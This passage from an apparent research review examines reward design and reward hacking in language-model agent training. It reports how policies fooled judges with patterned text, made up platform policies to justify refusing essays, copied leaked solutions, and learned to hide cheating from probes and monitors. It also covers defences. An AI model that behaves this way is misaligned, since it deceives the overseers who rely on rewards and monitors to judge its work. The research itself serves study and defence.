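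Sampled continuations don't become relatively faster in this way, because each one also has to run in the environment. Ten extra attempts' worth of continuations would add about two hours to every 12-minute attempt, plus the time needed to save and restore the environment. Singh and colleagues' result therefore probably applies to agents that learn from sampled continuations, but it is much weaker evidence about agents that learn from a judge's calls.

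GPU-hours can understate the cost of using a judge. In the phone-agent experiment by Wang, Gu and colleagues, each training run took about 100 GPU-hours, or roughly two days on two GPUs, whether the reward came from rules or a judge. That figure cannot include the computing for calls to GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2, which run on OpenAI's machines.

A fair comparison for agents would give every method the same total budget and charge it for:

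- every attempt, including those that the algorithm discards, and the machines that run the environments;
- the judge's calls and any sampled continuations;
- the attempts, labels and computing that went into training the judge;
- the runs spent on tuning the reward, with an equal allowance for tuning the outcome-only baseline.

The team using outcome rewards could then spend what it saved on something else, such as demonstrations. Wang and Ammanabrolu tested this in TextWorld, assuming that one demonstration costs as much as ten attempts. A small model trained on 1,000 attempts reached a 54% success rate. With the same budget split between 60 demonstrations and 400 attempts, it reached 85%, close to the 88% it reached with 5,000 attempts and no demonstrations. On longer games that it had not trained on, the success rates were 11% with attempts alone and 59% with the mixture. A judge for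 agents would therefore have to be compared with spending the money on demonstrations, as well as with plain GRPO. Neither Wang and Ammanabrolu nor Modecrua and colleagues made such a comparison for their dense rewards.

### Where the gains appear

Dense rewards help most when full success is rare but some attempts get further than others, as Li and Shi's argument about variance predicts. Long tasks usually have rewards that are both hard to reach and given only at the end. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) separates these two problems in a study of simpler learners. When both were present, the difficulty of reaching the reward was the main thing that slowed learning. If the same holds for language-model agents, partial credit helps mainly because more attempts earn something, not because the reward comes sooner.

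Hu, Pramanick and colleagues designed their reward for this situation. A program compares the agent's files with the known correct state at each stage of the work and computes a progress score Φ between 0 and 1. Each attempt earns 0.25 times its final Φ, plus 1 if it passes. Because Φ is not reset to zero at the end, the bonus still counts when GRPO compares total rewards, but the 1999 guarantee no longer holds. In one group of eight attempts at building a database, two agents submitted incomplete work, five ran out of context, and one finished the job but never submitted it. All eight received an outcome reward of 0, but their progress scores differed.

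The trained 27-billion-parameter model solved 28% of a set of difficult computing and mathematics tasks within five tries, 65% more than the model it started from. The starting model had not been trained on the new tasks, so this improvement combines the effect of the reward with the effect of training on those tasks.

Partial credit also has to go to actions that make full success more likely. Modecrua and colleagues use an easily copied check for this. Before training, they count how often each rewarded action occurs in successful and failed attempts. An action that is equally common in both should earn no reward.

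When an agent already succeeds often, dense rewards have less room to help, so they must require little extra computation. *AttnSR* (2026) derives its step rewards from the policy's own attention, with no extra attempts and no separate reward model. It raised a 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate on ALFWorld from 91.2% with ordinary PPO to 97.1%. This is better evidence for step rewards than Choudhury's AgentPRM results on the same game, which had no comparison with training on outcome rewards alone.

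No reward helps an agent whose limits on tool calls and context are too tight for it to make progress. When Wang and Ammanabrolu allowed their agent only 10 tool calls per attempt on SWE-Gym, it scored 3% both before and after training. It reached 22% when they allowed 40 calls and doubled its context length.

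## How agents learn to exploit the feedback

An agent learns to exploit a flaw in a judge or a rule only if the policy produces the flawed behaviour at least occasionally and the judge or rule rewards it. OpenAI's boat-racing agent could learn to circle in the lagoon only because it had entered it at some point. If a judge would accept an empty file as a finished report but the agent never submits one, the flaw does no harm.

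Developers who test a judge usually measure how much bad work it accepts, but seldom how often the agent in training would produce that kind of work. This frequency changes as the agent learns, as it did when the success rate of Choudhury's household agent fell from 82% to 70% under a fixed judge.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured both conditions before training and tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit. Their policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered mathematics problems in a single response. A language-model judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate program, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were actually correct.

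The team looked at 14 kinds of text that can fool such judges, including a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer is correct. They gave each pattern an exposure, the number of rewards it can expect to collect in one training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times F$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step (256 in these experiments), $p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of the pattern, and $F$ is the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern.

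In one run, the policy claimed in 2.13% of its responses to have found the answer with "advanced algorithms", without giving an answer. The judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems, so its exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33. The judge accepted a claim that certain theorems proved the answer correct more often, on 90% of problems, but the policy wrote that in only 0.59% of its responses, for an exposure of about 1.4. Starting at step 60, the policy exploited the "advanced algorithms" claim, which a developer who looked only at false-positive rates would have considered the smaller risk.

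The original model produced the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. To make the patterns more common, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the team rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how well it fooled the judges.

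They then did 36 training runs of 300 steps each. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three versions of the policy. Nine more used three other judges on hard problems, and the last three used a policy with nothing planted. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of test answers that were wrong, used the pattern and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 runs.

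| Predictor | Named the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The AUROC, measured on the main 24 runs, is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one. Guessing gives 0.5. By this measure, the false-positive rate predicts well which patterns will be exploited, and exposure improves on it only slightly. Exposure is much better than the false-positive rate at predicting which pattern the policy will exploit first.

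Of two related judges, the policy more often exploited the one that was more accurate on ordinary answers. That judge, fine-tuned to check answers, correctly judged 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from correctly judged 93.3%, and the policy exploited it in one run of three. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, while the original model did so on 13%. A recent, larger model does not necessarily do better. Qwen3.6, a judge with 35 billion parameters released in 2026, accepted the brace on 85% of problems, though it accepted hardly any of the other patterns. Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters, accepted almost none of the patterns, so the team did not train against it.

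Lyu and colleagues also used exposure to predict which pattern the policy would exploit first in ten further runs, and recorded the predictions beforehand. Six runs used policies with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and all six predictions were correct. In the other four runs, a rule blocked one pattern, and three predictions were correct. When the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited before, the policy began exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later than exploitation had begun in the original run.

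Exposure describes the starting policy, so it does not predict what happens after the policy learns to exploit the first flaw. In six of the 46 runs, the policy later learned a second pattern, and each time the judge accepted the second more often than the first.

### Why hard tasks invite exploitation

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight tries. No pattern took hold on easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven of eight, although some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4. On hard problems, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the 36 runs.

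GRPO's advantage explains much of this difference. If a judge accepts a share $q$ of the responses in a group, each accepted response gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

This gives +2.65 when the judge accepts one response in eight, but +0.58 when it accepts six. Lyu and colleagues' version gives values about 6% smaller because it calculates the standard deviation slightly differently. An exploit therefore tends to receive a higher value on a hard problem, where it is often the only accepted response in its group, than on an easy one, where the judge also accepts several correct answers.

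Exploits that the judge rejects also count, because they get a negative advantage. On average, a pattern with false-positive rate $F$ gets an advantage of roughly

$$\frac{F - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

so training promotes it only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other work. The "advanced algorithms" claim had an $F$ of 0.61. If the judge accepts 21% of all responses, as it did at the start of that run, the claim's average advantage is +0.98. At 64%, a typical share for the easy problems, it is −0.06. The same flaw in the same judge therefore grows in one case and slowly dies out in the other.

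An experiment with database queries fits this account. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) planted a table in each database holding the answers to half of the questions, and fine-tuned a model to read this table in about 17% of its test answers. During training, a program that checked only the query's result rewarded 39 of 60 such reads. The model still came to read the table in only about 2% of test answers, because the average reward was 0.65 for reading it and 0.88 for other queries. The experiment was a single 60-step run, and the paper suggests a harder test with questions that the model cannot solve.

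Agents with sparse rewards are in that position. Suppose the repair agent fixes 0.5% of bugs and a judge recognises every correct repair. In 256 attempts, the agent earns about 1.3 rewards for correct repairs. If it also ends 2% of its attempts with a false claim that all tests pass, and the judge accepts 61% of those claims, it earns about 3.1 more. Nearly all of these rewards will be the only ones in their groups of eight, so each accepted claim gets the same advantage of +2.65 as a real repair. Under DAPO, the agent would train mostly on false claims. The claims also resemble one another, while correct repairs differ from bug to bug, so the updates from the claims are more likely to reinforce one another.

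That calculation applies a result from short mathematics answers to long software tasks, and the experiment has other limits too. Lyu and colleagues trained one small model and watched for 14 patterns they already knew. In the main runs, the planted text made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and all 12 exploited runs began from the same three fine-tuned policies. The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only difference between them. The most important limit is that the three runs with nothing planted showed no exploitation. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about which flaw comes first, but very little about how often ordinary training ends in exploitation.

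Planting is less artificial than it looks, however, because most developers have an agent imitate other models' attempts before reinforcement learning begins. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which cheating in about 1% of such attempts was enough for it to return during reinforcement learning.

### Exploiting a rubric

A developer who read a few responses would notice an exploit as crude as a lone brace. Exploits of a rubric can be much harder to notice because the responses still look like answers. The experiments in this part and the next two also use single answers rather than agents.

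In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. They ran the training twice for each subject, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge that supplied the reward and once with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

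Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria the policy had just started getting credit for and counted how many all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training under the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, most of the new improvements credited to the policy were not real, in the panel's view. The share of false improvements rose during training, which may partly be because the policy was running out of real ones while false ones arrived at the same rate. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, suggest that the policy also got worse. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.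 Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern under the weaker judge, so a more capable policy did not avoid the problem.

In 36% of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer provided only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had left unsaid, and in 29% it accepted something related but less precise. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges. In the Dask repair, an error of the first type would be giving full marks on a criterion that asks for a fix to the reported case and to every other caller when the agent has fixed only the reported case.

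Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately biased the judge so that they could see when exploitation began. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. A larger model scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 whenever the answer had a particular irrelevant feature. They tested four such features on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health advice, and the Qwen model exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations.

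| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Health | 1.02 | step 68 |
| Certain words | Health | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | step 116 |
| A fixed format | Instructions | 0.86 | step 301 |
| Praise of its own answer | Health | 0.57 | step 460 |
| Praise of its own answer | Instructions | 0.53 | step 478 |

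The odds ratio compares a feature's odds of appearing in good answers with its odds in poor ones over the first 60 steps, so a ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in the good answers. Features with a low ratio generally took hold later than those with a ratio near 1, perhaps because early training on the real task was suppressing them. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the policy hardly ever produced the feature in the two combinations without exploitation, which would be consistent with the exposure explanation.

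Exploitation that began late was no less harmful. The runs with a bonus for self-praise showed nothing wrong at step 400, but the model's HealthBench score ended at 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. On a test of instruction following, the model scored 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a bonus. Exploitation of the bonuses for certain words and for blessings removed most of the HealthBench gain, but left the score slightly above its starting value.

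*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) took a program that checks written explanations exactly and degraded it in seven ways, each imitating a common shortcut in building verifiers. One version that accepted explanations it should have rejected lowered the true reward of 4-billion-parameter models in every repetition, and another version with the same fault, built differently, did even more damage. This agrees with evidence from code generation that false positives hurt training more than false negatives.

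### When the rubric leaves something out

A policy can also get worse while genuinely meeting every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model trained under the stronger judge with the model it started from. Strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but those comparing answers without one preferred the untrained model. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less often correct. Most criteria were about whether an answer mentioned something, so the policy learned to mention more. A better judge could not have prevented this, because the judge was applying the rubric correctly.

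Agents can also exploit hand-written rules. *In open RLVR, 'improvement' depends on the instrument* describes a model that earned reward only for the format of its answers. The share of answers in the right format rose from 44% to 100%, while accuracy collapsed from 23%. Even a small format bonus can have much the same effect when every attempt fails, because the bonus is then the only reward the model can earn.

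In *CoRe* (2026), a model that rewrites search queries for a video service exploited a learned judge and a length limit together. The judge scored how relevant the search results were, with a slight bias toward overlapping words, so the model learned to add clauses that mentioned several things the user might have meant. The system also cut off long queries before scoring them. As more and more rewrites exceeded the limit, the score stayed reasonably good, and the developers could not distinguish this model by its reward from one that was working properly.

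### Judges that reason before scoring

An obvious remedy is a judge that reasons before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests such as short essays. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They used these scores to train smaller Qwen models as judges, some that reasoned first and some that scored immediately. They then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the small judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps, and used GPT-OSS-120B to grade the results.

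| Judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate score, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, learned from scores only, 8 billion | 86.0 | Low |
| Reasoning, learned from GPT-OSS-120B's own reasoning, 4 billion | 85.9 | High |
| The same, 8 billion | 89.3 | High |

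Agreement with the standard, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (100 is perfect), was almost no help in predicting which judge would remain reliable during training. The third and fourth judges agreed with the standard equally well, but the policies exploited one in the usual way, with rising scores from the judge and poor scores from GPT-OSS-120B, while the other seemed to train excellent policies. Larger judges that scored immediately only delayed the decline, and writing a rubric for every request did not prevent it.

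The policies that seemed excellent had learned to exploit the judge. Their scores improved slowly for most of the run, then rose sharply somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and found the same trick throughout. When asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, the model refused, claiming that the platform's policy forbade it to write essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy banning that exact request. GPT-OSS-120B gave such answers high marks, even though its prompt already contained rules against manipulation. Adding rules aimed at this particular trick did not help.

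The judge that seemed to resist exploitation therefore shared the blind spots of the model checking it, which is unsurprising because it was trained to copy that model's reasoning. This also casts some doubt on Mahmoud and colleagues' more reassuring result, since their strong judge was the same GPT-OSS-120B, and their policy may not have found the trick. Their panel came from three different companies, which makes a shared blind spot less likely. But Liu and colleagues' trick took most of 1,000 steps to appear, so a flat exploitation rate over the first few hundred steps would not have ruled out the trick appearing later.

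The study has no large-scale human ratings, but a refused essay is clearly a failure even without them. It is less clear how the study applies to agents. An agent's judge can often check files or screens, where a made-up policy would have little effect, but a judge that reads only the agent's own account lacks that protection.

### What agents have done

Evidence about agents comes mostly from developers' descriptions of runs that went wrong. An agent can look for the answer as well as write persuasive text.

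*Maco-RL* (2026), which trains one agent on several kinds of task, gives the clearest numbers. In an early run, 12.3% of attempts at one set of coding tasks used a copy of the solution that the developers had left where the agent could find it. Among attempts that earned a reward, the share was 42.8%. These figures imply that an attempt that used a leaked solution was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that did not. Agents found the code in build folders, package archives and caches, and on SWE-bench Verified they retrieved the accepted fix from the repository's history.

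Here the agent exploited a program rather than a judge. The test results were correct, because the copied code worked. Relying on outcomes alone therefore doesn't protect a developer from exploitation. Looking up the answer has the largest advantage on hard repairs, where honest attempts succeed least often.

In the same project, a language model judge graded another set of tasks too leniently when the agent called tools incorrectly, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) reports a similar collapse in agents that had to produce spreadsheets and Word documents. The judge applied a rubric to the text and gave partial credit to plain text saved under a Word file's name. Agents submitted more and more of these broken files, and after step 40 the training reward collapsed while the policy's choices became increasingly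 random. Such a collapse is easier to notice than the usual case, in which the synthetic score keeps climbing.

*MEMENTO* (2026) trains an agent to take notes as it works through long documents, and reports that the agent frequently exploited its judge in early experiments. Every answer was then screened for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length, which suggests the agent had been using these to exploit the judge. The query rewriter in *CoRe* also learned to hedge, which works on any judge that looks for a match and ignores any extra content.

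Agents trained with hand-written rules usually learn to satisfy the rules without doing the task well. Agents trained with Li and Shi's penalties and no outcome reward learned to do nothing. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* (2026) had a better design, with a reward for the right answer, another for using words from the retrieved passages, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed calls. At step 1,302 its total reward was still rising while its accuracy was falling. Four of the five components can improve without a better answer, because an agent can search less, repeat fewer searches, format its calls properly and copy more words from the passages.

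These incidents show that agents learn to exploit feedback in ordinary training, even when nobody has planted a flaw for them to find. The controlled experiments on single answers could not show this. The incidents involve both judges and programs, but they don't show that either is safer, because each report describes one project, usually without a comparison run, and developers who saw no exploitation had less reason to write about it.

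### Whether the habit spreads

A policy that has learned to exploit one judge may do the same with other judges and on other tasks. Liu and colleagues tested their Llama policy on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different requests, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with another model's. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard requests, almost level with OpenAI's o3. This second policy had learned to add invented requirements to the user's request, and GPT-4.1, which it had never trained against, tended to mark the competing answer down for missing them.

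Wang, Hao and colleagues found more mixed results. After training on health advice with the bonus for self-praise, their model scored 3.3 on a writing benchmark, compared with 4.1 when trained without the bonus. After training on instruction following, the model trained with the bonus scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 compared with 8.5. They suspect that Arena-Hard's judge gave higher scores for some of the behavior the model had learned.

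More seriously, cheating during training may make a model misbehave in ways that have nothing to do with the reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in November 2025. According to the summary of their paper in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, models trained on exploitable rewards went on to show broader forms of misalignment. The models had learned to cheat on programming tasks by fooling the tests, so the feedback they exploited came from a program. *In open RLVR, 'improvement' depends on the instrument* reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have reproduced the effect with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes such an experiment, which used DAPO and tracked how often the model cheated and how often its reasoning mentioned cheating.

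We can't assume that this result carries over to learned judges. A model that forces a test to report success has clearly done something its developers did not want, and that may be part of why the behaviour spreads. Adding a few hedging clauses or covering one more rubric item is much closer to what developers ask for. Inventing policies, as the model did in Liu and colleagues' experiment, falls somewhere in between, but Liu and colleagues measured only that model's scores and did not test it for other kinds of misbehaviour.

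## How exploitation is detected and limited

### Attacking a rubric before training

A developer can look for flaws in a rubric before training starts by having another model try to exploit it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a loop of up to seven rounds. An attacker model writes a response that should satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect. If the response gets full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, a third model revises the rubric. The loop keeps the revision only if the response now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the revision preserves the other valid criteria.

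If a rubric for the Dask repair requires only that the reported case works and existing behaviour is unchanged, the attacker could meet both criteria by changing the chunk size from zero to one. Once the judge confirms that other code calling the shared function still fails, the revised rubric includes a criterion about that code.

On nine sets of questions, the rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. When the attacker only described possible defects, without writing a response that contained them, accuracy was 71.7%.

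Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 24.3% with the repaired rubrics, 22.8% with the best rival method's rubrics and 18.2% with rubrics written in one go. These results are only indirect evidence of less exploitation, because GPT-4.1 judged the responses, and GPT-4.1 also gave high marks to the policies that Liu, Yu and colleagues found to be exploiting their judges. The loop also can't repair a defect that its judge doesn't detect.

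*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checks rubrics against facts established in advance. Each of its 169 tasks asks for a conclusion that the supplied documents do not support, so an honest answer has to point out the lack of support. A certificate, which the rubric's author never sees, lists what an answer may and may not claim. A rubric fails if an attacker's answer violates the certificate but scores at least as well as an honest one.

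One task required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and gave no such probability. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet treated the absence of trials as a probability of zero, so an answer of "0.0%" scored 100 and the honest answer scored 36.

On the 150 tasks given to all eleven rubric-writing models, the attacker succeeded against 8% of rubrics by Claude Opus 5 and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, its success rate ranged from 36% to 98%, but it never succeeded against rubrics based on the certificates. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5.

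The measured rate depends heavily on which model checks the answers against the certificates. With the same 45 rubrics and attacks, it was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Stress-testing is therefore better for finding individual flaws to repair than for certifying that a rubric is safe. A capable attacker may also find flaws that the policy would never find, so Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure counts how often the starting policy produces each pattern.

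### Changing the rubric during training

A rubric that worked at the start of training may stop distinguishing between attempts once the policy meets all its criteria. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trains a model to write new criteria after reading the policy's latest responses. A separate, unchanging model then decides, yes or no, whether each response meets each criterion.

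The rubric writer earns reward for criteria that separate the responses. If a share $\bar v$ of the responses meets a criterion, that criterion contributes $\bar v(1-\bar v)$, weighted by its importance. Before weighting, a criterion that four of eight responses meet contributes 0.25, one that a single response meets contributes 0.11, and one that all eight meet contributes nothing. Once every response uses a trick to meet a criterion, the rubric writer therefore earns nothing for including that criterion.

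The reward for separation would stay the same if every yes and no were reversed, so it does not distinguish good criteria from bad ones. The rubric writer therefore also trains on example responses already ranked from best to worst, and receives a higher reward when its criteria reproduce the ranking. In tests, the rubrics identified better responses with an average accuracy of 58.1% when the writer was trained with both rewards, 56.9% without the ranked examples, and 52.7% without the reward for separation.

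An 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way won 67.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 58.5% when trained with fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model. In a second round, an updated rubric writer produced larger gains than the old one on all four writing benchmarks. Tencent now uses a model trained with the method to answer all queries in WeChat Search's AI answering service. None of these results directly measures exploitation, and the model that applies the criteria never changes, so a policy still has time to learn which outputs it wrongly scores highly. When all eight repairs fail, the rubric writer also earns a reward for any criterion that gives them different scores, such as whether the agent left a comment in the code, and only the ranked examples discourage this.

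In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric unchanged but leave out a random 30% or 50% of its criteria when computing the reward at each training step. They leave out the same criteria for every response in a group, so the scores remain comparable.

Suppose one response leads its group by four points, all from one criterion, and another leads by four points, one from each of four criteria. If the program drops each criterion with probability one half, both leads average two points, but the first is always four or zero, while the second is between one and three 87.5% of the time. Dropout thus makes the training signal noisier for a response that depends on one criterion, which should slow the learning of tricks aimed at that criterion. The team offers this as an intuition and has not shown that it explains the results.

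They trained Qwen models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to separate test questions without affecting the training. It costs at least 20 times as much per token, so using it for every reward would have been too expensive. This second judge is also a way to detect exploitation. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount cannot make its own score rise while the other falls, so a growing gap suggests that the policy is learning to please the training judge. Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies were:

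| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On the science questions, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a score ten points higher than the run with half the criteria dropped averaged late in training. Unlike dropout, though, early stopping needs a trusted score to show when the best point has passed. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Each result comes from a single run.

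Dropout is less effective when criteria are duplicated. If two criteria reward the same thing and the program drops each independently half the time, at least one remains 75% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together lowers this to 50%, and it improved results for all three model sizes and both subjects. But no form of dropout helps against a trick that fools the judge on every criterion at once, like the invented policies in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment.

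### Exploring with step scores and training on outcomes

Step scores can also help an agent find successful attempts without serving as its training reward. *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a temporary copy of the agent and trains it on a judge's step scores for three updates. The copy then attempts some tasks, and *RSPO* replaces the judge's scores with the true outcomes. The main agent trains on outcomes alone, with seven-eighths of its data from its own attempts and one-eighth from the copy's most successful ones. The cycle then repeats with a new copy.

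If the judge overrates browsing in WebShop, the copy may browse too much, but the main agent gets no reward for those attempts unless they end in the right purchase. When the team trained an agent on the judge's scores alone, its average score rose throughout while its success rate rose and then fell. Average success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model over three runs were:

| Algorithm | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with RSPO | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with RSPO |
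|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.0% | 74.7% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| GiGPO | 88.8% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| PPO | 68.0% | 76.6% | 57.3% | 69.3% |

The gains were smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, which the team attributes to that model producing more varied attempts on its own. Several gains, including those over GRPO, were no larger than the variation between runs.

RSPO requires more training than the table suggests, because the reported count includes only the main agent's updates and the copies need as many again. The extra training does not seem to explain the gain by itself. When the copies trained on outcomes instead of step scores, WebShop success was 64.1%, about the same as for GRPO alone. But the comparison does not show what GRPO would have achieved with twice as many updates.

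The method can fail if the copy rarely succeeds. When the program picked the copy's attempts at random instead of taking the most successful, WebShop success fell to 12.8%, which the team attributes to the many failures among the attempts picked. If the copy never succeeds, the program has no better attempts to pick, and the main agent again gets groups of attempts that all score zero.

### Penalising what a monitor catches

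Many developers would start with a more direct method, running a second model to detect exploitation and penalising whatever it flags. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In their main environment, the model solved programming problems in a single response and could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests. The monitors were either a probe that read the model's activations or a prompted judge with 235 billion parameters. They repeated each experiment ten times.

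With a plain penalty from either monitor, most runs still ended in cheating, and the trained models were much worse at programming than a model trained without the loophole. The policy trained against the judge learned to make its cheating look innocent. It added an explanation after the code in 29% of cheating responses, up from 5% without a monitor, and printed labelled test cases in 21%, also up from 5%. The policy trained against the probe first used kinds of cheating that the probe already missed, and later shifted its activations so that the probe scored the same text lower.

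For comparison, the team built artificial monitors that had access to the correct answers but randomly gave wrong ones. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as the real monitors, even where the real ones had been equally or more accurate before training. An agent can learn to trigger a real monitor's errors, while random errors average out.

Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating. Heavier ones stopped it more often but also taught the policy to evade the probe. With the heaviest penalties, which were proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. Screening, which drops flagged responses from training instead of penalising them, stopped the policy from shifting its activations, but some runs still cheated in ways the probe missed. Screening brought no benefit with judges.

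Two other changes, using a more capable judge and using easier problems, helped more consistently. Four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones tended to stay accurate longer. The final model solved 19.4% of problems with GLM 5.1 as the monitor and 12.7% with the original judge. Easier problems also reduced cheating, as expected from Lyu and colleagues' results. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easy ones.

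On two other tasks, the team then combined a more sensitive threshold and easier problems with either a stronger judge or screening by a probe. In medical conversations, where the flawed reward favoured agreeing with the patient, both monitors brought wrongful agreement down to the level of a model trained without the flaw. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge did not reduce it. In biography writing, where the model could increase its reward by inventing facts, the judge fully suppressed the exploit but the probe hardly reduced it.

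These results are encouraging for a developer who already knows what the exploit looks like. Setting the monitors' thresholds required examples of that exploit or a similar one, which a developer wouldn't have for a new kind of exploit. The study also covers only one small model, which wrote no reasoning and answered in a single turn, so it doesn't show how an agent would evade a monitor over 84 steps.

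### Giving no credit for later rewards

An agent can also exploit its feedback over several steps, by doing something early on that makes a later reward easier to get. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes the incentive to learn such plans. As Farquhar and colleagues (2025) explain in *MONA*, the agent chooses each action to maximise

$$r^I_t + r^A_t$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward at step $t$, and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person or a model. Rewards from later steps never count toward the credit for an earlier action.

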